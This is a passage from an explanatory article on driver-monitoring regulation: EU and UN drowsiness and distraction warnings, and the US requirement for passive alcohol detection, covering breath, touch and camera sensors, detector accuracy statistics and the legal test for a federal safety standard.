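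The rule covers trucks and buses as well as cars. Traffic Technology Today reported in July 2026 that systems based only on steering or lane-keeping are generally not enough to meet it, so manufacturers typically need sensors that track the driver's head and eyes. Smart Eye, which supplies such systems, estimated the European market at 15 million vehicles a year.

Small manufacturers have more time to comply. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026), the distraction requirement has applied to new small-series types since 7 July 2026 and will apply to every newly registered small-series vehicle from 7 July 2028. The Commission also gave makers of special purpose vehicles two extra years. Small-series vehicles are exempt if the driver's seat reference point is no more than 450 millimetres above the ground, which will mostly help makers of low sports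 cars.

### The UN regulations and other countries

UN Regulations 182 and 183, due to take effect on 20 October 2026, add the EU's drowsiness and distraction warnings to the wider UN type-approval system, but neither obliges a country to require the systems in its cars. The UK Department for Transport's *Mandating vehicle safety technologies in GB type approval* (2026) explains that the British government, as a party to the UN type-approval agreement, lets vehicles that meet UN regulations onto its market but does not make every regulation compulsory.

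The UN texts will probably change. The working group that drafted them has proposed extending its mandate until October 2028 to write a new version of both, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DDADWS informal group*. Australia, which wrote much of the draft drowsiness regulation, sent the group a paper in October 2025, before the vote, on ways to improve the next version. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 182* also lists proposals on test protocols, scoring drowsiness from video and designing warnings "beyond beeps and icons".

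The UK government has decided to follow the EU rules in Great Britain, but the legislation has not yet taken effect. Northern Ireland already applies the rules under its post-Brexit arrangements. For Great Britain, the Department for Transport proposed requiring 18 safety technologies in new mass-produced vehicles, with the two EU regulations as the technical standard for drowsiness and distraction. The government confirmed the plan in July 2026. New vehicle types will have to comply 12 months after the legislation takes effect, up from the six months first proposed, according to Road Safety GB's *Government confirms plan to mandate new vehicle safety technologies* (2026). The government left out the alcohol interlock interface because Britain has no wider policy on interlocks and the interface alone would achieve little.

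Most British buyers will probably get the warnings anyway because, as the department points out, manufacturers generally use the same designs for Britain and the EU. The law will mainly affect models that would otherwise lack the warnings.

Japan has a guideline on driver monitoring systems, which the standards body JASIC presented to the UN working group in June 2025. Unlike the EU's rules, the guideline is not binding, so a manufacturer can sell a car without following it. In April 2025, China presented the same group with its national standard for driver attention monitoring, GB/T 41797-2022, which is a recommended standard, as the "T" indicates. India is outside the UN type-approval agreement, so neither UN regulation applies there, though India could write similar rules of its own.

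### Do the warnings prevent crashes?

The official documents contain more information about how often fatigue and distraction contribute to crashes than about how many crashes warnings would prevent. When the Commission wrote the drowsiness rule, it estimated that fatigue was a factor in 10 to 25 percent of EU road crashes. For distraction, it cited estimates of a similar size and said they were probably too low.

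If fatigue plays a part in 10 to 25 percent of crashes, a minimally compliant drowsiness system that catches 40 percent of drowsy episodes could prevent at most roughly 4 to 10 percent of crashes. This estimate assumes that every warned driver stops or recovers in time, that fatigue alone caused the crash, and that the system works on every road and at every speed. None of these assumptions is true, so the real effect must be well below that range, although a good system could do much better than the legal minimum.

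A larger British estimate comes from a study commissioned by the Department for Transport, which found that the EU's package of safety technologies could prevent more than 758,000 collisions and 65,000 casualties in the UK over 15 years. TRL's *Cost and benefit analysis of new vehicle safety technologies* (2024) divides the package into 19 parts, including automatic emergency braking, speed assistance and stronger crash protection. Some of these work without any response from the driver. The totals support the package as a whole, but they can't show that drowsiness or distraction warnings would be worth requiring on their own.

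Crash records will not soon show whether the distraction warning reduces crashes, because new cars got it at the same time as other safety equipment. The European Commission lists emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists, better forward vision and a larger area of protective glass among the requirements that took effect on the same day. If cars built after July 2026 crash less, it will be hard to tell which feature is responsible. A better comparison is between new cars with and without the warning during the two years when both were on sale, though the cars that had it were also more recent designs.

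The case for the distraction warning rests mainly on how it works. Long glances away from the road are dangerous, the system can measure them directly, and a sound can end them. This is a good argument for warning about long glances, provided drivers leave the warning on. The case for the drowsiness warning is weaker. The car has to infer tiredness and may miss most episodes. A chime also doesn't make anyone less tired, so the warning helps only if the driver takes it as a reason to stop.

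False alarms could undermine both warnings. Drivers can silence either one until they next start the car, and frequent false alarms give them more reason to do so. Neither approval test limits false alarms, so a manufacturer could improve its detection score by making the system more sensitive, even if drivers then get more false warnings. A limit on false warnings per hour of ordinary driving would close this gap. Manufacturers could measure the rate in the drowsiness trials they already run by counting the warnings that sound while volunteers rate themselves as alert.

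## Detecting alcohol passively by breath, touch or camera

Section 24220 requires alcohol detection systems to work "passively", meaning without any help from the driver, just as a European car can detect that a driver has looked down for too long. This requirement applies under all three of the section's definitions and rules out ignition interlocks, although NHTSA regards them as proven for convicted drivers.

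Engineers have tried to replace the breath into a tube with passive breath sensors, touch sensors and cameras.

### What counts as passive

NHTSA calls a system "passive" if it works without direct action from the people in the vehicle. This is best read as excluding systems that require the driver to do something only for the sensor. A literal reading would exclude almost every system, because drivers must at least breathe, sit down and start the car.

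A breath sensor above the steering column that works only when the driver faces it is still passive, because drivers look ahead anyway. It would stop being passive if the car asked them to lean forward and puff at it, even without a tube. NHTSA made this distinction in its 2024 notice, which contrasted an earlier sensor that needs a "directed breath", a short puff from close by, with the version still in development.

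Some designs are passive only part of the time. *Development of the DADSS Breath Alcohol Sensor System for Automobiles* (Lukas, Allen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sensor that samples ordinary breathing but may prompt the driver for a brief puff if the sample is poor, for example because the driver is wearing a mask. A regulator could reasonably allow such prompts if they were rare, since the alternatives are to strand a sober driver or let an untested one drive.

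A start button that detects alcohol through the driver's finger is harder to fit within the literal definition of "passive", because pressing a button is a direct action. But the driver presses it to start the car, and the sensor requires nothing more. NHTSA seems to accept this reasoning, since it describes touch sensors as designed to detect alcohol passively. The reasoning would not hold if the driver also had to take off a glove or hold a finger in one exact position for several seconds.

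Researchers use "passive" more loosely than NHTSA does. *Review of Technology to Prevent Alcohol- and Drug-Impaired Crashes* (Pollard, Nadler and Melnik, 2024), written for NHTSA, includes sensors that a driver blows towards among "minimally invasive and passive" technologies. Lukas and colleagues call their breath samples passive because nobody blew into a tube, although they told volunteers when to exhale and in which direction. Neither method would be passive under NHTSA's definition.

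### How a breath sensor corrects for dilution

Alcohol from a driver's breath becomes very dilute as it spreads through a car. *Passive Sensing of Driver Intoxication* (2006), an early paper on the idea, gave a concentration as low as 0.3 parts per million for a closed cabin with a legally drunk driver. Air from deep in the lungs of a driver with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08% contains roughly 200 parts per million, so the concentration in cabin air can be several hundred times lower. The sensor must also determine how much of its sample is breath.

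DADSS, the research programme that NHTSA runs with carmakers, solves this by measuring carbon dioxide as well:

1. Alcohol passes from the blood into the air deep in the lungs. US breath tests assume that blood holds 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of this air, and DADSS uses the same ratio.
2. The driver breathes out. About 5 percent of deep-lung air (50,000 parts per million) is carbon dioxide, against 350 to 450 parts per million in ordinary air.
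3. The breath mixes with cabin air. This dilutes the alcohol and the carbon dioxide equally, so the ratio between them stays the same.
4. A fan draws the mixture into a small chamber and infrared light passes through it. Each gas absorbs light at its own wavelengths, so the loss of light at those wavelengths shows how much of the gas is present.
5. Software uses the carbon dioxide reading to calculate the dilution, then scales up the alcohol reading by the same factor.

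Ignoring small corrections, the calculation is:

$$\text{alcohol in breath} = \text{alcohol measured} \times \frac{50{,}000}{\text{CO}_2\text{ measured} - \text{CO}_2\text{ in background air}}$$

If the sensor finds 2,500 parts per million of carbon dioxide above the background, breath makes up about a twentieth of the sample. An alcohol reading of 10 parts per million then corresponds to about 200 parts per million in undiluted breath, which is close to the legal limit.

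The 2,100 ratio is an average. Lukas and colleagues cite research in which it ranged from 1,128 to 2,989. A driver with a true BAC of 0.05 would get a reading of about 0.093 at the lowest ratio, and a driver at 0.10 would get a reading of 0.07 at the highest. Every breath test that assumes a fixed ratio, including those the police use, can make these errors.

The carbon dioxide method also assumes that the alcohol and carbon dioxide both came from the driver. A drunk passenger exhales both, so the passenger's breath looks like a valid sample. If a passenger at 0.16 supplied a fifth of the breath reaching the sensor and a sober driver supplied the rest, the reading would be about 0.03. If each supplied half, it would be 0.08, enough to stop the sober driver. Conversely, a driver at 0.10 would produce a reading of 0.075 if a quarter of the breath came from a sober passenger.

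The main protection against detecting a passenger's alcohol is to put the sensor where the driver's breath dominates. According to NHTSA's *In-Vehicle Alcohol Detection Research* (2024), a progress report on DADSS, researchers studied how breath moves around a cabin with the ventilation running and passengers aboard, then chose positions above the steering column and in the driver's door. A demonstration car described by TAC, an Australian road safety body, has two more prototype sensors, above the glovebox and in the passenger's door, because the developers are still looking for the best place.

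Hand sanitiser causes a different error because its vapour adds alcohol but no carbon dioxide. If breath made up a twentieth of the sample, only 10 parts per million of sanitiser vapour at the sensor would give a sober driver a reading near the limit. With undiluted breath, it would take about 200 parts per million, so dilute samples are easier to contaminate. Many sanitisers contain ethanol, the same molecule as in wine, so an infrared sensor cannot distinguish the two sources.

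Software might distinguish alcohol on the driver's breath from vapour off someone's hands by checking whether alcohol and carbon dioxide rise and fall together as the driver breathes. Vapour from hands should not follow this pattern. DADSS researchers have written an algorithm that combines several exhalations, but each extra breath delays the driver.

Police face a similar problem with hand-held "sniffers" that detect any alcohol in the air of a car. At a 2016 hearing, a Canadian MP asked about perfume and alcohol rubs and was told that stray alcohol is usually too diffuse to give a strong reading (openparliament.ca, 2016). An officer can also follow a sniffer with a proper breath test. An in-car system would need its own second test to catch false readings, because no officer would be there to check them.

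The time since the last drink also affects the result. Alcohol stays in the mouth for 15 to 20 minutes after a drink and can make a reading too high. Someone who finishes a drink and drives off at once may also pass at the start and be over the limit half an hour later. In the DADSS trials, volunteers' ratings of how drunk they felt followed their alcohol levels and peaked about 50 minutes after drinking. A sensor that samples throughout the trip could catch a driver who goes over the limit after setting off, but the car would already be moving.

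### What the breath trials measured

Between November 2015 and August 2023, researchers at McLean Hospital in Massachusetts tested DADSS breath sensors on 70 volunteers over 187 study days. The volunteers drank measured doses, mostly of vodka, and sat in a recliner while a pump drew their blood. Every two or five minutes they exhaled towards sensors mounted on microphone stands.

Lukas and colleagues matched 9,163 sensor readings with blood samples taken within three minutes. Across concentrations from zero to 0.22, the correlation between breath and blood was 0.89, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, so the readings left about a fifth of the variation in blood alcohol unexplained. This is strong evidence that the sensor measures alcohol in diluted breath, but weaker evidence that it can separate drivers just above 0.08 from those just below, because a wide range of concentrations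 makes a high correlation easier to get.

The sensors also read too high on average. On the researchers' fitted line, a reading of 0.08 corresponded to a blood level of about 0.074, and a reading of about 0.088 corresponded to a blood level at the legal limit. The researchers adjusted the readings to remove this bias, but they calculated the adjustment from the same trials, so new data are needed to show how well it works.

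The sample was also limited to 70 healthy volunteers, three quarters of them under 32, who were measured repeatedly. More than half of the matched readings came from the oldest sensor version in the study. Only 621 came from generation 3.3, the version DADSS developed for fleets, and none came from generation 4, the passive sensor meant for ordinary cars. The DADSS programme funded the research.

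Evidence from real cabins is thinner. In *Passive In-Vehicle Driver Breath Alcohol Detection* (2017), Ljungblad, Hök and colleagues recorded alcohol and carbon dioxide while people got into a car and prepared to drive. They combined the sensor signals with images from a camera aimed at the driver, and concluded that passive detection was feasible but involved trade-offs. One obvious trade-off is speed. The system in the 2006 paper ordinarily took a minute and a half to give a valid result, because it collected alcohol vapour and released it in a concentrated burst once a minute.

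In the year to September 2022, DADSS researchers repeated the exercise with sober and intoxicated people getting into a car normally, and used the recordings to develop an algorithm intended to classify the driver's state quickly and correctly. This is much closer to what section 24220 requires than the hospital trials were, but the researchers had not yet validated the algorithm by the end of that period.

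DADSS has also tested sensors on the road with two state governments, Virginia, which joined in 2016, and Maryland, which joined in 2019. In the year to September 2022, the Maryland programme's test vehicles covered 23,363 miles in 2,819 hours and collected 58,305 breath samples, about one every three minutes. This driving helps show whether the hardware survives heat, cold and daily use, but it is a poor test of whether it detects drunk drivers, because state employees at work are presumably nearly all sober. It is also not direct evidence about passive detection, because state test vehicles carry directed-breath sensors, according to NHTSA's 2026 report to Congress.

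Researchers give alcohol to passengers to get positive readings on the road. By the end of September 2022, a separate set of controlled driving studies had produced 21,773 samples in the equivalent of 77 days. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request* describes a further field test with dosed passengers, meant to show how breath and touch sensors perform in varied conditions. Using passengers is a sensible compromise, though a passenger with nothing to do may not move, talk or breathe quite like a driver.

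### Reading alcohol through the skin

A touch sensor shines near-infrared laser light into the tissue. Alcohol absorbs certain wavelengths more strongly than others, but so do water and other substances. The sensor therefore compares the light returned at many wavelengths. DADSS researchers settled on 40 wavelengths as the best number for distinguishing alcohol from the other substances.

A second detector measures light that has not entered the skin, so software can tell a change in the tissue from a change in the laser. A statistical model developed using people with known alcohol levels then converts the pattern into an estimated BAC.

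Pollard and colleagues judged that tissue measurement could be more accurate than the alternatives, provided that engineers could fit it into a car at a reasonable price. A drunk passenger's breath cannot affect the measurement because it does not sample air. But a sober passenger could reach across and press the start button, so the car would also need to confirm that the finger it read was the driver's.

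The human evidence is at an early stage. In the first test with alcohol on a new laboratory bench system, one volunteer drank enough to reach a target alcohol level of 0.12, then kept the base of their thumb on the sensor for about five hours, with one break. Software predicted alcohol from the data, but researchers had designed the session to build the initial model, and a driver will touch a button only briefly.

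The researchers then asked people to place their hands on the sensor repeatedly, with guides moulded for different hand sizes. Small differences in placement were potentially the largest source of error. That is a serious problem for a start button, which people press quickly and at different angles. Later laboratory tests detected alcohol in several more volunteers.

DADSS suspended its touch work in April 2025 to finish the breath sensor, citing major funding delays. The programme says a consortium led by a large supplier independently validated the approach that year, but that the sensor still needs work on size, cost and durability. Other companies are still developing touch sensors. *Equipamento mede nível de álcool do motorista dentro do veículo* (Automotive Business, July 2026) reported that Aumovio, a car parts supplier, and the sensor company trinamiX had developed a fingerprint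 sensor that detects alcohol before the driver sets off.

### Inferring intoxication from the face and the driving

Cameras are passive by any definition, since the driver doesn't have to do anything to be seen. To find the effects of alcohol, software detects gaze events such as fixations, when the gaze rests on one point, and saccades, the rapid jumps between points. It can combine these with data on steering, speed and lane position.

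Developers record volunteers driving sober and after drinking, then train a model to tell the recordings apart. In a customer's car, the model scores how closely the driver's behaviour resembles that of the drunk volunteers. The manufacturer decides which score is high enough for the car to act.

Tests of such a model can overstate its accuracy if recordings of the same volunteers appear in both the training data and the test data, because the model may do well partly by having learned how those people look and drive. Testing it on drivers who aren't in the training data is a much better guide to how it will work for customers. Simulator results are also uncertain, because people may watch a screen differently from a real road.

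*Vision-based Analysis of Driver Activity and Driving Performance* (2023) cites a study from the same year in which Koch and colleagues found that eye and head movements, which are ordinary driver-monitoring signals, helped to identify drivers who had been drinking, including those above a BAC of 0.05. The paper's own experiment used a driving simulator and a thermal camera to test whether heat patterns in the face also reveal intoxication.

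*Using Visual and Vehicular Sensors for Driver Behavior Analysis* (2023), a survey, lists a neural network that identified drunk drivers from video of their faces with 89.62 percent accuracy, and a system that reached 97 percent by combining a camera with alcohol and temperature sensors. Adding an alcohol sensor probably helps a great deal, although the two systems come from separate studies and the difference could have other causes. The survey recommends larger samples and more varied traffic before such systems are put to practical use.

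*Evaluating Driver Perceptions of Integrated Safety Monitoring Systems for Alcohol Impairment* (2025) gives more recent and less favourable figures for camera-based detection, from 0.73 to 0.81 depending on the configuration. These figures are the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen drunk driver a higher score than a randomly chosen sober one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The system would therefore rank about 19% to 27% of such pairs the wrong way round. That might be good enough to prompt a warning or a second test, but it is a weak basis for stopping a car.

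Prendez, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Driver Monitoring Systems for Alcohol Impairment Detection*, another review for NHTSA, found too little clinical evidence to support detecting alcohol from cameras alone. They thought driving data were unlikely to show whether alcohol, tiredness or distraction caused poor driving. They considered systems that combine several kinds of sensor more promising, and mentioned prototypes from Nissan and Toyota that pair cameras with measurements of alcohol in breath or sweat.

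Cameras can keep gathering evidence during the trip. IIHS, the insurers' safety institute, expects DADSS sensors to miss some drivers over the limit, because their designers also have to avoid flagging sober ones. It sees driver monitoring as a possible way to catch those drivers. But a camera system needs to watch some driving first. John Noble of Seeing Machines, an Australian company that sells driver monitoring systems, told Autonomous Vehicle International that accurate alcohol detection remains difficult, especially at the start of a journey.

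### What is on sale

NHTSA's two 2024 reviews looked for any technology a manufacturer could install. Pollard and colleagues examined more than 200 technologies and found no production-ready vehicle system that specifically detected alcohol. Prendez and colleagues started with 331, including many of the 241 examples MADD had sent to the agency. They found no commercial product that could estimate a driver's alcohol level or identify alcohol impairment during driving. Only three of the camera systems were claimed to detect alcohol impairment.

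The closest option they found was the directed-breath sensor from DADSS, which they considered ready for production. It detects the presence of alcohol, and a fleet owner can set its threshold as high as 0.04. DADSS began licensing it in 2021, the trucking company Schneider National has taken part in trials, and the first commercial products appeared in 2023, according to DADSS. An employer can ask its drivers to puff at the sensor before every shift, but a carmaker could not use it to satisfy section 24220 because it isn't passive.

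Both reviews relied heavily on public documents and interviews, and neither team tested the products. The larger review covered technology only up to October 2022. Still, the overall finding has held up. In February 2026 NHTSA reported that no production vehicle could passively measure a BAC of 0.08 or above, and that error rates near the limit were still unacceptably high.

Suppliers have been more optimistic. In September 2025 Seeing Machines announced that its cameras could detect alcohol impairment to the level that Euro NCAP requires. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the company's technology was in 3.7 million cars and 60,000 trucks. Those vehicles have systems for distraction and drowsiness, so the figures are evidence that Seeing Machines can supply carmakers but not that its alcohol detection works. NHTSA cited the announcement as the only effort it knew of to bring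 camera-based alcohol detection to production vehicles.

The company has advised NHTSA to require distraction and drowsiness detection first, then alcohol detection, and interventions last. This order would suit a business that already sells the first two, but it also matches the state of the technology.

Its Swedish competitor Smart Eye has an order from a Japanese manufacturer, which will install a Smart Eye system with alcohol detection in two models due to enter production in 2028, according to Construction Equipment Guide's *The Day is Coming When Managers Will Detect Alcohol Impairment* (2026). Smart Eye said this was the first delivery in which it had included the feature. The order is modest, worth an estimated 50 million Swedish kronor over the life of the models. Smart Eye argues that the cameras cars already need for detecting distraction and drowsiness could detect alcohol too.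 If so, the extra cost would mostly be software, which may explain why suppliers are pursuing cameras despite the weaker evidence.

Magna, a large Canadian supplier, says its alcohol-sensing system is mature enough to go into vehicles, though it expects cost, size and accuracy to improve.

The passive DADSS breath sensor has repeatedly fallen behind schedule. The programme first planned to finish the design by the end of 2024. In December 2024, NHTSA expected carmakers to be able to license it by the end of 2025. DADSS now expects to complete development around the end of 2026 and start licensing in early 2027. For now, companies can get prototypes of an earlier version, but only for internal testing.

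In early 2026 a large supplier assessed the sensor for DADSS and concluded that it was on a credible path to mass production, with no shortage of components. Carmakers would still need 18 to 24 months to build it into a vehicle. If the current schedule holds, the first cars with it could go on sale between autumn 2028 and early 2029.

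## How accurate an alcohol detector must be

Section 24220 requires a car to detect an impaired driver "accurately" but does not specify an accuracy rate, and NHTSA has not yet settled on one. The rate has to be very high because almost every driver tested will be sober, and even a small error rate would produce many false alarms over hundreds of billions of trips.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

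Two percentages describe a detector's accuracy. **Sensitivity** is the share of drivers over the limit whom it flags, and those it misses are false negatives. **Specificity** is the share of drivers under the limit whom it doesn't flag, and those it does flag are false positives.

A driver whose car will not start has more reason to care about the **predictive value** of the alarm, which is the chance that a flagged driver really is over the limit. It depends on how common drunk driving is as well as on the detector:

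$$\text{predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

In its February 2026 report to Congress, NHTSA cites 227 billion driving trips a year and a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. From these figures, *p*, the share of trips with an impaired driver, is about 0.056 percent, or one trip in 1,800.

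Suppose every car had a detector with a sensitivity and a specificity of 99.9 percent. A year of driving would look like this:

| | Impaired driver | Sober driver |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 126.9 million trips | 226.9 million trips |
| Not flagged | 127,000 trips | 226.6 billion trips |

Only about 36 percent of the alarms would be correct. For every drunk driver it stopped, the system would stop nearly two sober ones.

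A single accuracy percentage does not distinguish missed impaired drivers from false alarms. A detector that never flagged anybody would be right on 99.94 percent of trips, which is higher than 99.9 percent, but it would prevent no impaired driving. A useful standard therefore needs separate figures for sensitivity and specificity, and the specificity requirement is harder to meet. The next table holds sensitivity at 99.9 percent and varies specificity.

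| Specificity | Sober trips flagged each year | Share of alarms that are correct | How often a sober driver making 1,000 trips a year is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.3 billion | 5% | 10 times a year |
| 99.9% | 227 million | 36% | Once a year |
| 99.99% | 23 million | 85% | Once in 10 years |
| 99.999% | 2.3 million | 98% | Once in 100 years |

Lower sensitivity reduces the share of alarms that are correct much less than lower specificity does. At a specificity of 99.99 percent, a detector that caught only 90 percent of impaired drivers would still be right in 83 percent of its alarms.

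### NHTSA's smaller number

NHTSA told Congress that 99.9 percent accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both sober drivers stopped and impaired drivers missed. But a 0.1 percent error rate over 227 billion trips gives 227 million errors. The agency doesn't show its calculation or state a narrower assumption that would explain the difference.

Its range would be right if cars with the system made fewer than about 100 billion trips a year, which fits the early years of a rule, when most cars on the road would be older. It might also be right if errors occurred mainly among people who had been drinking, which would fit the same passage's complaint about the error rate "around the legal limit". Both explanations are guesses. In December 2023, Ann Carlson, then NHTSA's acting head, simply multiplied the number of trips by the error rate, according to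 Autoblog's *NHTSA's proposal to require anti drunk driving tech is up for public comment* (2023). She estimated close to a billion trips a day and said that 99.9 percent accuracy could mean a million false positives.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, went further in its comments to NHTSA, arguing that even 99.99 percent accuracy would be unacceptable because one error in 10,000 would still disrupt millions of trips. The arithmetic is correct, but the total makes the burden on each person sound heavier than it is, because a typical driver would get one false alarm in a decade. Whether that is tolerable depends mostly on how quickly the driver could clear the error.

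### Setting the trigger above 0.08

These calculations treat every sober trip as equally likely to be wrongly flagged, but random error in an alcohol sensor matters most when the driver's BAC is near the limit. The table assumes a sensor that is right on average, with errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of 0.01, so about two thirds of its readings fall within 0.01 of the driver's true BAC. It gives the chance that one reading would flag a driver.

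| Driver's true BAC | Car acts at 0.08 | Car acts at 0.10 | Car acts at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 0.07 | 16% | 0.1% | Almost never |
| 0.08 | 50% | 2% | Almost never |
| 0.10 | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| 0.12 | Almost always | 98% | 50% |
| 0.15 | Almost always | Almost always | 99.9% |

Real sensors may do worse than this, because natural variation between people can by itself make a driver with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.10 read 0.07 on a breath test.

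Raising the trigger from 0.08 to 0.10 cuts the chance of stopping a driver at 0.07 from about one in six to less than one in 700, but the detector then misses half of the drivers at 0.10. Lives saved would fall by less than detections, because about two thirds of alcohol-related deaths involve a driver at 0.15 or above.

NHTSA raised the idea of a two-phase approach in its 2024 notice. The first phase would target drivers at 0.15 or higher, with a camera or other vehicle data supporting the alcohol sensor. The second would lower the limit to 0.08 once the sensors had improved. A trigger of exactly 0.15 would miss half of the drivers at 0.15, so a car meant to catch them should act at a lower reading, perhaps 0.12. NHTSA presented only the second phase as meeting the accuracy that section 24220 requires.

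A higher trigger does less to prevent false alarms for drivers who have drunk nothing. In this example, random error would essentially never lift their reading from zero to 0.08. Their false alarms would come from hand sanitiser, a drunk passenger or a faulty sensor, which can produce high readings too.

### Measuring twice

A car could take a second reading before acting. If the errors were independent, a detector with a specificity of 99.9 percent would wrongly flag a sober driver twice in a row once in a million trips. False alarms would fall from 227 million a year to about 227,000, and more than 99 percent of alarms would be correct. The number of trips with a missed driver would only double, to about 254,000 a year.

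However, errors are unlikely to be independent. Sanitiser vapour that causes one false alarm will probably still be in the air ten seconds later. If half of the false alarms recurred on the second reading, 113 million would remain and only 53 percent of alarms would be correct. If a tenth recurred, 85 percent of alarms would be correct.

The Automotive Coalition for Traffic Safety (2024), which runs the DADSS programme with NHTSA, told the agency that the programme's sensors can take several readings in succession before a trip begins. A second reading from a different kind of sensor would help more, because the same contamination is less likely to distort both readings. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), the main carmakers' association in the United States, suggested such a "second stage" check but warned of extra cost and possible public resistance.

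Letting a stopped driver try again makes it more likely that a driver over the limit will pass. With a trigger at 0.08 and the error assumed above, a driver at 0.09 has a 16 percent chance of passing each test and about a 50 percent chance of passing at least one of four independent tests. Repeated readings reduce false alarms only if the rule also limits retries or combines all the readings into one result.

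The same problem affects cars that keep measuring during the trip. A detector that took ten independent readings on a half-hour drive, each with a specificity of 99.9 percent, would flag about 1 percent of sober trips if one positive reading were enough. NHTSA asked in its notice whether cars should measure continuously. If the standard requires this, it should set its accuracy requirement for the whole trip.

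### Errors that fall on the same people

An average false positive rate also doesn't show how the errors are distributed among drivers. If 227 million drivers each made 1,000 trips a year, a rate of 0.1 percent could mean one false alarm a year for each driver, or 227,000 drivers wrongly flagged on every trip and no false alarms for the rest. The national rate would be the same, but in the second case 227,000 people would be unable to use their cars.

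Real errors would probably be somewhere in between, and some groups at risk of repeated false positives are easy to identify. Nurses use hand sanitiser all day, taxi drivers and designated drivers regularly carry drunk passengers, and a camera might misread the same driver's drooping eyelid every morning. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation told NHTSA that nobody knows how many conditions could cause a false positive, giving age, fitness and squinting into the sun as examples.

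Misses can also cluster in particular drivers. Someone whose breath always reads low could learn that the car starts after five drinks and treat that as permission. Such misses are more dangerous than random ones because the same person gets through every time.

A standard could deal with clustering by setting a minimum performance for each group or individual in the manufacturer's trials, as well as for the average. It could also require another way for a wrongly flagged driver to prove they are sober.

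### What the trip count leaves out

The trip model's results depend heavily on the number of impaired trips, its least certain input. The CDC's estimate of 127 million episodes comes from a survey of self-reported drinking and driving, so the true total is probably higher, and the survey does not define "impaired" as a BAC of 0.08. If there were five times as many impaired trips, 74 percent of the alarms from the 99.9 percent detector would be correct instead of 36 percent. The share of trips with an impaired driver also varies by time of day, so an alarm at 2 a.m. on a Sunday is more likely to be correct than one at 8 a.m. on a Tuesday.

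The model also treats all errors as equal, although missing a drunk driver and delaying a sober one do very different harm. NHTSA puts the societal cost of deaths in crashes related to alcohol impairment at about $165 billion for 2023, or about $730 for each of the 227 million false alarms. If a 99.9 percent detector in every car prevented all of those deaths, it would be worth having as long as the average false alarm did less than $730 of harm. Most would do much less if the driver could clear them in a minute. At 99.99 percent specificity, the break-even figure would be about $7,300.

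This is a best case, because some drunk drivers would borrow an older car or get a sober friend to start theirs, and some deaths would happen anyway. False alarms would also harm some people much more than others. Carlson's example was a person trying to reach a hospital in an emergency, and an average doesn't reflect how severe that harm is. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to dismiss a detector merely because most of its alarms are false. A more serious danger is that sober owners, annoyed by false alarms, would disable the system in cars that drunk drivers also use.

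### The legal test for a safety standard

That danger is also a legal question, because the rule that section 24220 requires must still pass the three-part test in 49 U.S.C. 30111.

To be lawful, a standard must be practicable in terms of technology, cost and public acceptance. According to the case law summarised in NHTSA's notice, a standard should not rest on technology with many known problems and no agreed way to solve them, but the technology need not be ready when the agency issues the rule. The cost must not be prohibitive for the industry. A federal appeals court also held in 1979 that NHTSA has to consider how the public will react, because it would be hard to call a system practicable if it "so annoyed motorists that they deactivated it". False positives therefore directly affect whether a standard is lawful.

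To **meet the need for safety**, a standard must bring a real reduction in deaths or injuries, but it doesn't have to be perfect. It sets a minimum, and a detector that missed one drunk driver in ten could still meet the need. The Supreme Court said in 1983 that NHTSA should weigh costs as well as benefits while treating safety as the most important factor.

**Objective** has a strict meaning that comes largely from *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation*, a 1972 Sixth Circuit decision. Carmakers had challenged a rule requiring passive restraints, which in practice meant airbags. The court held that an objective test must give identical results when engineers duplicate the conditions exactly, and that instruments, not human opinion, must decide the outcome. It found NHTSA's specification for the crash-test dummy too loose, because two dummies that both met it could behave differently in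 the same crash. The court accepted that NHTSA could demand technology the industry had not finished developing, but it sent the rule back for the agency to specify a better dummy.

### Replacing the drunk volunteer

Testing with drunk volunteers would fall further short of that standard than testing with the 1972 dummy did. Two people who drink the same amount reach different alcohol levels at different times, and each person's level changes during the test. A car might pass with one volunteer and fail with the next, and a manufacturer could not know in advance whom NHTSA would choose.

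The Automotive Coalition for Traffic Safety called dosing people with alcohol for compliance tests "simply not practical" because it takes time, money, special training and close supervision. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation opposes it because people's physiology varies.

Sample size is a further obstacle. To show with 95 percent confidence that a detector wrongly flags no more than one sober driver in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 independent sober tests without a single error, and about 30,000 for one in 10,000. Human studies are far smaller. *Is in-vehicle technology better than humans at identifying alcohol impairment* (Eichelberger, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a simulator study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, tested a camera system on 36 adults, once sober and at four alcohol levels. That design can show whether eye measurements change with drinking,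 but even 36 sober drives without a false alarm would only rule out a false-alarm rate above about 8 percent.

The Coalition is building a counterpart to the crash-test dummy for testing breath sensors. Its in-Vehicle Simulated Breath device sits in the driver's seat and exhales. Engineers can set it to breathe normally or puff at the sensor, with either alcohol-free breath or an exact alcohol concentration. The Coalition wants the device to represent people and seating positions from the 5th to the 95th percentile. NHTSA has its own prototype breath device and is also exploring a substitute for a finger on a touch sensor.

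A compliance test might use a machine that exhales alcohol at a level just below the limit, then just above it, and check that the car responds correctly each time. Engineers could repeat this with the windows open, the fan on and a second machine exhaling alcohol from the passenger seat. At one breath a minute, a machine could deliver 30,000 sober breaths in three weeks.

However, those 30,000 breaths would all come from the same artificial driver, modeled on an average person. The test therefore cannot show how often a sensor misreads people who differ from the average, and a car could pass it perfectly yet repeatedly stop the same sober driver. Manufacturers would still need human trials during development, and the Coalition plans to check that its device's results match those from human trials. After sale, complaints and repair records would be the best evidence of the real false alarm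 rate.

NHTSA wants to measure how a vehicle's design affects a breath or touch alcohol reading, but no production vehicle has a system that takes these readings.

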